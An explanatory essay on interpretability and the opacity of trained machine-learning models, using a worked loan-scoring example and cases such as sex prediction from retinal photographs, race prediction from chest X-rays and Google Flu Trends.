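# Can trained machine-learning models be explained after the fact?

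## What it means to explain a trained model

In machine learning, a person writes a procedure for fitting a function to data, and a computer carries it out. The result is a trained model, a function whose parameters (also called weights) are numbers set by the fitting rather than chosen by a person. Banks use trained models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. Many of these models predict well, but often nobody can say how, including the people who built them. The research field that tries to find out is called interpretability or explainable AI. Much of its work produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure generates after training. What would count as success is less clear than these names suggest. Lipton (2016) reviewed the field's papers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*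 and found that they used "interpretability" for several different ideas, often without defining it.

### Training a loan model

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers. Each record holds two input variables (the measured quantities that the model receives), yearly income and existing debt, both in units of $10,000, together with the outcome: repaid or defaulted. The bank's programmers pick a simple form for the model:

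score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line squeezes any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training has to find values for the parameters, w₁, w₂ and b.

All three parameters start at zero, so every applicant gets a probability of 50%. The first record is a borrower with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 who repaid. The error is usually measured as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so here it is 0.69. Calculus shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. For this model, the change to each weight is the product of a small step size, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, and the matching input. For b, the input counts as 1. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.25, w₂ becomes 0.10 and b becomes 0.05, which raises the same borrower's probability to 82%.

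The next record has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a default. The current parameters give this borrower a 77% chance of repaying, which is far too high, so the adjustment lowers w₁ to 0.02, w₂ to −0.21 and b to −0.03. After two records, debt counts against an applicant, though nobody programmed that rule. The second adjustment also brings the first borrower's chance of repaying back down to 41%, which is why training runs through the records many times, in small steps, until the error stops falling.

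Suppose training settles at w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −1.1 and b = −1, and the bank lends to anyone above 75%, a cutoff it chooses independently of training. An applicant named Ines earns $50,000 and owes $20,000. Her score is 0.8 and her probability is 69%, so the bank refuses her.

A loan officer could also have written a program that refuses Ines, with the rule "no loan if debt exceeds 35% of income". The officer might explain the 35 by pointing to past losses or a regulation, or admit that it was a guess. But the only available explanation for the −1.1 is that this value, together with the other two, made the error small on those records. A model can also fit past records by using the wrong pattern. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. An image classifier trained on it might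 label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same collection.

Large models are trained with the same loop. A language model starts with billions or even trillions of random parameters and is trained to predict the next word in a snippet of text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a separate algorithm nudges the parameters after each attempt to make the correct word slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. People design this loop. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand that code in a university course, but there is no comparable course on what the trained network's millions of weights do.

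### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings. In the 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this. The first is secrecy, when a company or government agency keeps the workings to itself. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables at once and the scale and style of human reasoning.

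Secrecy, lack of skill and the mismatch need different remedies, as the loan model illustrates. If the bank hides the model's three numbers, it can end the secrecy by publishing them. If Ines has never met an exponential, someone can teach her how it works. The mismatch hardly arises with a model this small, but it does when an engineer with every relevant qualification has all the parameters of a large network and still cannot follow what the network does. Disclosure and education are not enough in that case. Whether anyone can explain a finished model after the fact is mainly a question about this mismatch.

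Lillicrap and Kording argue that researchers can inspect everything in a trained network, and so in one sense have a complete description of it, but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. They argue that a meaningful understanding has so far always needed a description short enough to hold in mind. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing, and a person who knows those rules understands the strategy. For Go, nobody has found a short set of rules that plays anywhere near as well as the best networks.

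Anyone with a network's weights can compute its exact output for any input, but this doesn't explain the network, because the person still has to run it to find out what it will do with the next input. Quanta Magazine makes the same complaint about language models, that their parameters and internal measurements are all available but are of little use to a person who wants to predict the response to a new prompt. The 2019 verdict does need some updating, because researchers have since identified procedures that language models use for a few small tasks, such as simple arithmetic or retrieving a word from earlier in a sentence.

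### Four requests that sound like one

When Ines asks the bank to explain its model, she could mean any of four things, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

She might want to know how the whole model works. Lipton calls this transparency and distinguishes three versions of it. A model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it always reaches a single solution. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, every branch may be readable ("blood pressure over 150") even though no one could work through the whole tree. Lipton therefore denies that simple-looking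 types of model are inherently interpretable. Even a readable weight can be misread, because it depends on which other inputs the model has. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the −1.1 in the loan model is the weight on debt when income is the only other input, and it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of debt on repayment.

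More likely, Ines wants to know why the model gave this output for her. The bank can answer that without the formula, by telling her that she would have got the loan with about $3,750 more income or about $2,750 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, one of several post-hoc kinds, and a computer can search for one even when the model is far too large for a person to read. Lipton remarks that people's explanations of their own decisions are probably post-hoc too, since the way a person reaches a decision may be quite distinct from the way they explain it.

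Neither answer shows her whether the output is right. For that she needs a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), following Tajouri and colleagues, distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Those reasons may have nothing to do with what caused the decision. "Right" is also ambiguous. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call a loan decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. They call it epistemically correct if it matches the result of applying the cutoff to the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's recorded characteristics. Suppose that 69% of people with Ines's income and debt repay, which is below the cutoff, and that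 she is one of them. The refusal is then epistemically correct but normatively wrong, and no study of the weights would reveal that.

Justification can also be possible without explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" for the use of a model across everyone it affects. They note that the standard way to establish reliability is to measure errors on records kept out of training. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it does require future applicants to resemble those in the test. Models sometimes fail in use after excellent test results because conditions changed or because the model relied on a misleading pattern. Some researchers use explanations to try to catch such failures, while others think that cleaner data and automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs work better.

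Finally, Ines may want to contest the refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, provides for a right to contest automated decisions. The advice to earn $3,750 more is what the literature calls recourse, a way to get a different answer next time. It doesn't help her contest the refusal, because it presupposes that the refusal was correct. She needs evidence that the bank got it wrong, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue the standard post-hoc explanations rarely provide. If an explanation showed that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, that would suggest the model goes wrong on some cases like hers, but it might still be right about her. Better grounds would be that equally good models disagree about her, that the bank overlooked decisive evidence, or that her file contains a mistake. If Ines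 had already paid off $5,000 of the debt on record, the correct inputs would give her 79% and the loan. She could find that mistake from her file alone, but the burden of finding it falls on her. Huang and Grote, by contrast, assign the task of showing that a model is reliable to its developers and the institution that uses it.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Two of the four requests, those about how the model works and why it gave an output, require an explanation that is true of the model. The standard term for this is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

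"Reasoning process" is a vague phrase to apply to a model, whether it has three weights or a trillion. A more workable definition is that a faithful explanation correctly predicts what the model does when someone changes its inputs or internals. If training had left the debt weight at zero and the bank still blamed Ines's debt in its letter to her, most readers would accept the explanation. But anyone who lowered the debt figure and reran the model would get the same output.

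Explanations like that letter are easy to produce by accident. One method trains a second system to write explanations using examples that people wrote, so it learns how a good explanation sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can't be relied on to notice the problem, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing explanations indirectly, by whether they help people do their jobs. In their thought experiment, a system highlights the words that supposedly drove each output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights never show what drove the output.

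The remaining option is to test the model itself, for example by deleting the supposedly decisive words to see whether the output changes. Almost any method fails such tests somewhere, because an explanation shorter than the model has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation might be good enough for one task or region of inputs but not another. This seems right, but it makes faithfulness harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a collection of proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it classes faithfulness as an open problem.

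### From outside and from inside

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many of those tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. A second bank could work out the loan formula in advance for every income and debt up to $200,000, store the answers in a table, and look applicants up. The two systems would agree on all ordinary applications, so comparing inputs with outputs on those applications would not tell them apart. Ines has no reason to care about the difference, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens at an income of $300,000, or after someone edits one of the stored numbers.

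Explaining a model's behaviour from outside means varying the inputs and recording the outputs. This works on any model, even one whose weights are secret, and suits questions about a single decision. Reverse engineering means working out from a model's internals what algorithm it carries out, and suits questions about how the model solves a whole class of problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) break reverse engineering into three steps: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Researchers can check a description by changing the parameters or the activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. For example, they can record some activations while a language model processes one prompt, insert them while it processes another, and see whether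 the output changes as the description predicts.

According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have switched off one part of a network and found that other parts took over its function, so an unchanged output does not prove that the part was idle. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but has now moved towards safety work that should pay off within 6 to 18 months. The team still studies the inside of models. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an outside observer to read.

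## Why learning from large data sets produces rules nobody can read

The loan model is readable because it has two inputs and three parameters. A lender that wants fewer bad loans will add inputs such as card balances, missed payments and job history, perhaps until the model has a hundred. The lender may also replace the simple formula with a neural network, a model built from many small computing units called neurons. Both changes make the model harder to read, but for different reasons.

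### Many inputs

Burrell's 2016 article uses a spam filter to show what happens when only the number of inputs grows. The filter has one input for each word on a long list, set to 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Training gives each word a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words present and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. This is much like the loan model's score with far more inputs, and anyone can look up any weight.

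Suppose a spam filter checks an email from someone claiming to be a banker's widow who needs help moving $15 million abroad. With invented weights, "our" (0.5), "visit" (0.4), "please" (0.3), "will" (0.3) and "dollar" (0.3) add up to 1.8, and "wrote" (−0.4) and "Thursday" (−0.3) lower the total to 1.1. The filter blocks the email because the total is above the threshold of 1. This sum is a perfectly faithful explanation of the decision. As the weights imply, deleting "please" lowers the total to 0.8 and the email gets through.

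But nobody would give that sum as a reason for calling the email a scam. Burrell points out that people recognise spam by its genre, such as phishing or advance-fee fraud, while the filter ignores even word order. Shuffling the widow's letter into gibberish would leave its score at 1.1. Many of the words that Burrell's filter associated with spam were banal and mean little in isolation. In a longer email, the score would be the sum of hundreds of small contributions, and no single word would decide it.

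### Interactions among inputs

A reader of the filter can at least consider one word at a time. That isn't possible when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the bank adds a term to its score, 0.1 × income × debt. Previously, another $10,000 of debt lowered every applicant's score by 1.1. Now it changes the score by −1.1 + 0.1 × income, which is a drop of 0.6 for someone earning $50,000, no change at $110,000, and a rise of 0.4 at $150,000. The −1.1 is still in the formula, but by itself it gives the effect of debt only for applicants with no income.

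Two inputs make one pair. In general, n inputs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the possible interactions grow much faster than the inputs:

| Inputs considered together | Combinations among 100 inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 |

An analyst who spent one minute on each set of three inputs, working forty hours a week, would need about 67 weeks to get through them all. The sets of four would take more than thirty years. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values, and those inputs form about 11.3 billion pairs. Most combinations probably don't matter to the outcome, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do, and with so many, some will match past records by chance.

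More time would not be enough, because people also struggle to hold a single large interaction in mind. Participants in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, a task chosen because it is hard to break into smaller problems. Their accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction they did no better than chance. Someone with software and a month to work might do better, but a network's output can depend on all hundred inputs jointly.

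### Many parameters

A neural network doesn't list its interactions anywhere. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then bends the result, for example by replacing any negative total with zero. The neurons in the next layer take these outputs as their inputs. The bend creates interactions, since a small rise in income can change a neuron's output only if the other inputs have already brought its total to zero or above. A modest network with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 neurons each and one output has 1,103,001 parameters.

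A network's weights are hard to interpret individually because each one's effect on the output depends on the weights before and after it. Size alone might be manageable. A telephone directory with a million entries is readable because each entry means the same thing whatever the others contain. A neuron's position within its layer is also arbitrary, since swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, so knowing what the fourth neuron does in one network doesn't tell us what the fourth neuron does in another.

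### No pressure towards human concepts

Large computer programs also have many interdependent parts, but programmers usually organise them around concepts that other programmers know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) contrasts machine learning with older artificial intelligence, in which people wrote the rules. Those rules were limited to what the programmers could think up, so someone could inspect the code and work out the output.

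Training, by contrast, adjusts the parameters only to reduce error. The loan model's error formula has no term for whether the parameters correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise, such as "steady job" or "living beyond one's means". If a mixture of income, postcode and card balance that has no name gives a slightly lower error, training will move the parameters towards it.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry, where a psychiatrist traditionally helps to choose what a model should measure in brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can defend the choice in psychiatric terms. A newer approach leaves this choice to training. The network slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, and training sets the weights. The resulting numbers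 may predict a diagnosis well without corresponding to any quantity that psychiatrists can name. Ratti also describes later work by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which stresses that representations in neural networks are distributed. Many neurons may together represent one feature while each helps to represent many others, possibly because the network stores more features than it has neurons.

Training doesn't push networks away from human concepts either. A network may come to represent a familiar concept if it predicts well, which is one reason reverse engineering sometimes succeeds. But an engineer can't assume it has. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information that happened to be in the picture.

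### Training and retraining

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent and only the trained network "opaque". But a person can know every step of a procedure and still be unable to predict its result.

The loan model's first two records show how this can happen. After training on them in their original order, the model gave the borrower who repaid a 41% chance of repaying. Training on them in the opposite order gives w₁ = 0.23, w₂ = −0.05 and b = 0.03, and the same borrower's chance is 75%. For this simple model, the difference fades with further training, because with enough varied records its error has a single lowest point. A neural network's error generally has many low points, and chance events early in training can determine which one it reaches.

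Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. Weather forecasters cannot measure the atmosphere exactly. Machine-learning researchers can record every weight at every step and have the exact rule for the next step, but they still struggle to predict the result. Each weight's adjustment depends on the current values of the other weights and affects how those weights are adjusted later. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the retrained network changed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. In another, a network learned to classify regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and then more varied ones. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when training switched to the varied shapes.

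Companies make models even harder to understand by retraining them as new data arrives. Walmsley argues that after repeated changes, developers can quickly stop understanding how their own system works. If Ines's bank retrains its model every quarter, an explanation of the January model may be wrong for the April one, and so may the advice that another $3,750 of income would get her the loan.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these sensitivities would fundamentally change how the models learn. They suspect that looking for ways to reduce it, other than designing interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". These claims go further than their evidence. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why training produced certain parameters and not knowing why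 a network gives a certain output for a certain input. Stein and Raidl's examples concern the first. An unpredictable training run could still produce an algorithm that someone can read.

### Opaque to whom?

The most influential definition of opacity makes it relative to a knower, so the common claim that neural networks are inherently opaque is hard to take literally. The definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which discusses scientific simulations, where a computer may perform far more steps than anyone could check. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to a knower, human or not, if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

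The loan model was therefore opaque to Ines before she saw the formula, but not to the programmer who trained it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes more generally that a system is opaque only to someone, not in itself. It also takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. San Pedro adds, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that a system can be more or less opaque. On this view, "inherently opaque" can at most mean "opaque to every human being, with any resources people are likely to have".

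Whether a network is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements are relevant. Humphreys says this varies with the kind of process, and notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. If every multiplication counts, a large network is essentially opaque to everyone, but so is a spreadsheet that adds up a billion numbers, even though nobody finds its total mysterious. If the relevant elements are a few patterns that drive the output, the opacity could end when someone finds them. Humphreys similarly accepts that, in simulations, the opacity between equations and their application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a computer. So what is impossible for humans to know depends partly on the mathematics they have so far.

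Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people studying them. A possible example is a rule that has no description much shorter than itself. Formal results show how hard it can be to find short explanations, and where none exists, no amount of training or patience would help a person find one. But a being with a vast memory would not need a short description, so even this opacity may depend on who is trying to understand the rule.

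### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build systems for a purpose, and before using one they decide that it is good enough. They have reasons for that decision, which others can demand to see. If the people affected cannot find out what they need, Kroll blames those in control, who could have documented and tested the system properly or allowed outsiders to check it. Complexity does not excuse them, since aviation systems are also complex and still come with strong safety guarantees. On this view, critics of black boxes should examine the decision to use a system rather than its machinery.

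Kroll wants outsiders to examine both a system's design and its behaviour. One of his examples of examining behaviour is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American bail decisions to score the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company treated its calculations as a trade secret, but Kroll can still explain the disparity. It follows mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the design requirement that a given score should correspond to the same risk for everyone. Training data can be just as informative. Walmsley describes a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of them men. Anyone who knew this could see why the tool marked down CVs containing words related to women.

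This may be the most useful kind of knowledge for a regulator, but it wouldn't tell Ines why her bank refused her. If the bank adopted the million-parameter network and followed Kroll's advice fully, it would publish the network's purpose, its hundred inputs, a description of the training records, the cutoff, the error rates for different groups and the bank's reasons for preferring this model to the alternatives. Ines could then judge whether the bank had acted responsibly. But two networks with the same purpose, data and test results could reach different decisions on her application, and every published document would be true of both.

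Kroll concedes that learning systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism and that audits are not guaranteed to uncover one. It is also hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. Kroll calls that inability a design choice and argues that policy should focus on whether a system is fit for its purpose instead of seeking an explanation for each output. That may well be the better policy, but it replaces Ines's question with a different one. Walmsley separates the two, noting that openness about a system's developers and users may be easy to achieve, while openness about its inner workings is often much harder.

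### Scale, method and choice

If the bank now published all 1,103,001 parameters and promised never to retrain, it would end the secrecy and the quarterly changes, both of which it chose. The bank also makes choices earlier, when it decides which inputs to collect and which mistakes are worse. Ratti emphasizes such decisions to argue that people keep partial control over systems whose internals they cannot read. A hospital, for instance, has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a tumour, and it can explain that decision to anyone.

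Readers still could not understand the published network, because it would have too many inputs, too many possible interactions among them and too many parameters whose effects depend on one another. A smaller network would reduce these problems. It would not give the remaining neurons familiar meanings or make the result of training easy to predict, because training adjusts all the parameters together only to reduce error.

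Using a large network is also a choice, and Kroll is right that somebody should answer for it. How free that choice is depends on the task. The bank can go back to its three-parameter formula if it accepts whatever accuracy it loses, but the makers of a Go program have no comparably good set of readable rules.

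## Finding relationships nobody had seen, and explaining them

One reason to accept an unreadable model is that it may have found a pattern nobody knew about. Such a pattern is harder to explain than a loan decision. A bank can easily tell an applicant that a network turned them down because of missed payments. But if a network detects something in medical images that no doctor has noticed, there may be no word for it, and a description in familiar terms may leave out what was new. A model can add more in subjects people know less about, but people also have fewer concepts for describing what it finds there.

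Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe what people know and what a machine represents as two overlapping sets. Most interpretability research deals with the overlap. A discovery lies in the part that only the machine represents, so people have to learn a new concept before they can understand the explanation.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Eye doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to do this with photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In both groups the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen man had a 97% chance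 of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

To find out what the networks relied on, the team made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. They made them with smaller, less powerful networks trained for the purpose. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each network was predicting looked at 100 images and found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These maps explain little, because they show a location but not what differs there between men and women, and because the smaller networks may have relied on different cues from the original ones.

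Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result in the three years since. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, but their network correctly classified only 78.6% of photographs from an outside source.

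Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps as a source of guesses. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then altered some photographs by computer to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained thick blood vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. The researchers turned such observations into 14 measurements. Nine differed significantly between the sexes in 100 new photographs, and five of those differences held up in another 400. Men had a darker area around the disc, and their vessels had more branches, more junctions, a greater total length and wider coverage of one quadrant of the retina.

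These differences are small. The largest, in the number of junctions, is 0.3 standard deviations. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more junctions than a randomly chosen woman only 58% of the time. Combining features helps. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults for a set of known, measurable features, which is still far below 0.97. Delavari's network, which learned from far fewer photographs than Poplin's, was also much weaker, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79 on two test sets. It may therefore have missed cues that Poplin's networks found.

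The published version, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, reports an experiment with 26 ophthalmologists. They initially judged sex no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts, but improved substantially after the researchers taught them the new features. Yet a 2026 study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the networks' accuracy as elusive.

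### Race in X-rays

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three American collections of chest X-rays from about 244,000 patients. The AUCs for recognising Black, white and Asian patients ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 on unseen X-rays from the collection a network was trained on, and from 0.89 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two.

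The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), looked for the cue by elimination. A model given only body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given only the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at best, so neither could account for the result. Dimming the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or above. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, blanking out any one made little difference, and a network given only the top left square still reached 0.87. They also filtered out the broad shapes until radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, and networks trained on these images still recognised race. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible.

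Later work has narrowed the possibilities. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, so that no anatomy remained. From these counts alone, a model predicted race with an AUC of 0.77.

The shades of grey in an X-ray depend partly on how it was taken. *Reading Race* had argued that such differences could not fully explain the result, because two of the collections came from hospitals that imaged all patients in the same places and in the same way. But *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings do matter, and Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, list the direction from which the X-ray was taken as a major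 contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of white and Asian patients, attributes the networks' success largely to confounders, which are non-biological factors that happen to correlate with race in the records. A study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reached a similar conclusion after finding that predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals but predictions of race did not carry over well. The X-ray result most likely comes from a mixture of many weak cues, a good part of them technical, but nobody has a complete list.

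It matters whether a diagnostic network picks up the same cues. In *Reading Race*, researchers froze a network trained for diagnosis and trained a small add-on to predict race from its activations, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on a network trained with several precautions against bias and got an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but didn't lower it on X-rays from the original hospital. Neither experiment shows that the diagnoses depended on race, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

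The retina and X-ray networks were about equally accurate, but at least part of the pattern in the retina is anatomy, while much of the pattern in the X-rays may reflect how hospitals take them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues describe a way to tell such cases apart in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). They train an image generator that can change one visual attribute at a time, keep the attributes that most affect a network's predictions, and show the altered images to a panel that includes doctors and social scientists. For a network that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye, one of those attributes was eye make-up, probably because women wear more of it and are more often anaemic.

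### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used an easily understood relationship between having flu and searching for information about it. To build the system, Ginsberg and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier note in *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences* that finding the best predictors meant testing 450 million mathematical models. The final version combined 45 searches. For weeks not used to fit the model, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, which took a week or two longer to appear.

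The system then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated about twice as many flu-related visits as the official figures showed. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, the developers had fitted 50 million search terms to 1,152 data points, which meant that many were bound to match by coincidence. Some of the best matches concerned high school basketball, whose season overlaps with the flu season, and the developers had to remove them by hand. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, so the number of flu searches could rise even if no more people were ill.

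### How many patterns appear by chance

Suppose a researcher tests 100,000 variables that have nothing to do with a disease, and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. On average, 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 variables will pass by coincidence.

Now suppose that 100 of the 100,000 variables do matter, and that the test detects 80% of real effects. The researcher keeps the variables that pass and tests them again on fresh data, and then does the same once more:

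| Round | False hits | True hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,995 | 80 | 2% |
| 2 | 250 | 64 | 20% |
| 3 | 12 | 51 | 80% |

The alternative is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 100,000 gives 0.00005%, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%, but a test that strict will miss many weak effects. Delavari and colleagues combined the two approaches. They tested 14 measurements and got nine hits, where chance would produce 0.7 on average. They then retested on new photographs, corrected for the number of tests, and were left with five. These are not five separate discoveries, because branches, junctions and total length all measure how dense the vessel network is. Delavari and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for trying about 40 measurements on one set of photographs with no correction, which would give about two false hits if none of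 the measurements mattered.

A neural network can run into this problem even when nobody specifies which combinations to test, since a hundred inputs form about 75 million sets of five. Testing on new data will expose most of the coincidences. Confounders are harder to detect this way because they produce real patterns, which may also appear in the new data. The X-ray networks did well on images from other hospitals, but that did not mean the pattern was biological.

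### Whether correlation is enough

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that very large data sets would make scientific models obsolete. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote. Anderson held up Google as the example to follow, since it had come to dominate advertising through statistics, without any theory of advertising.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier took a milder view in their 2013 book *Big Data*, arguing that it is often enough to know what happens without knowing why. They also saw that predictions made this way could be hard to explain. One of their examples was Cynthia Rudin's program for predicting which manholes in New York might catch fire. It started from 106 predictors, and Rudin could explain to the electricity company's managers why some manholes ranked highest. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier asked what she could have told the managers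 if a computer had generated 601 predictors, most with tiny weights, that together were more accurate. They proposed a new profession of auditors, "algorithmists", who would check such systems on behalf of everyone else.

This position is reasonable for manholes, because the company has to inspect them in some order and a wasted inspection costs little. It is less reasonable to claim that science in general could work this way.

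Calude and Longo (2017) attack that claim in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, using theorems that show certain patterns must appear in any large enough collection. For example, if each of the numbers 1 to 9 is coloured red or blue, some three evenly spaced numbers, such as 2, 5 and 8, must have the same colour. Eight numbers can be coloured without this happening. Longer patterns and more colours need more numbers, but with enough numbers the pattern must appear, even if the colours are chosen at random. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it would also appear in random data, and they conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

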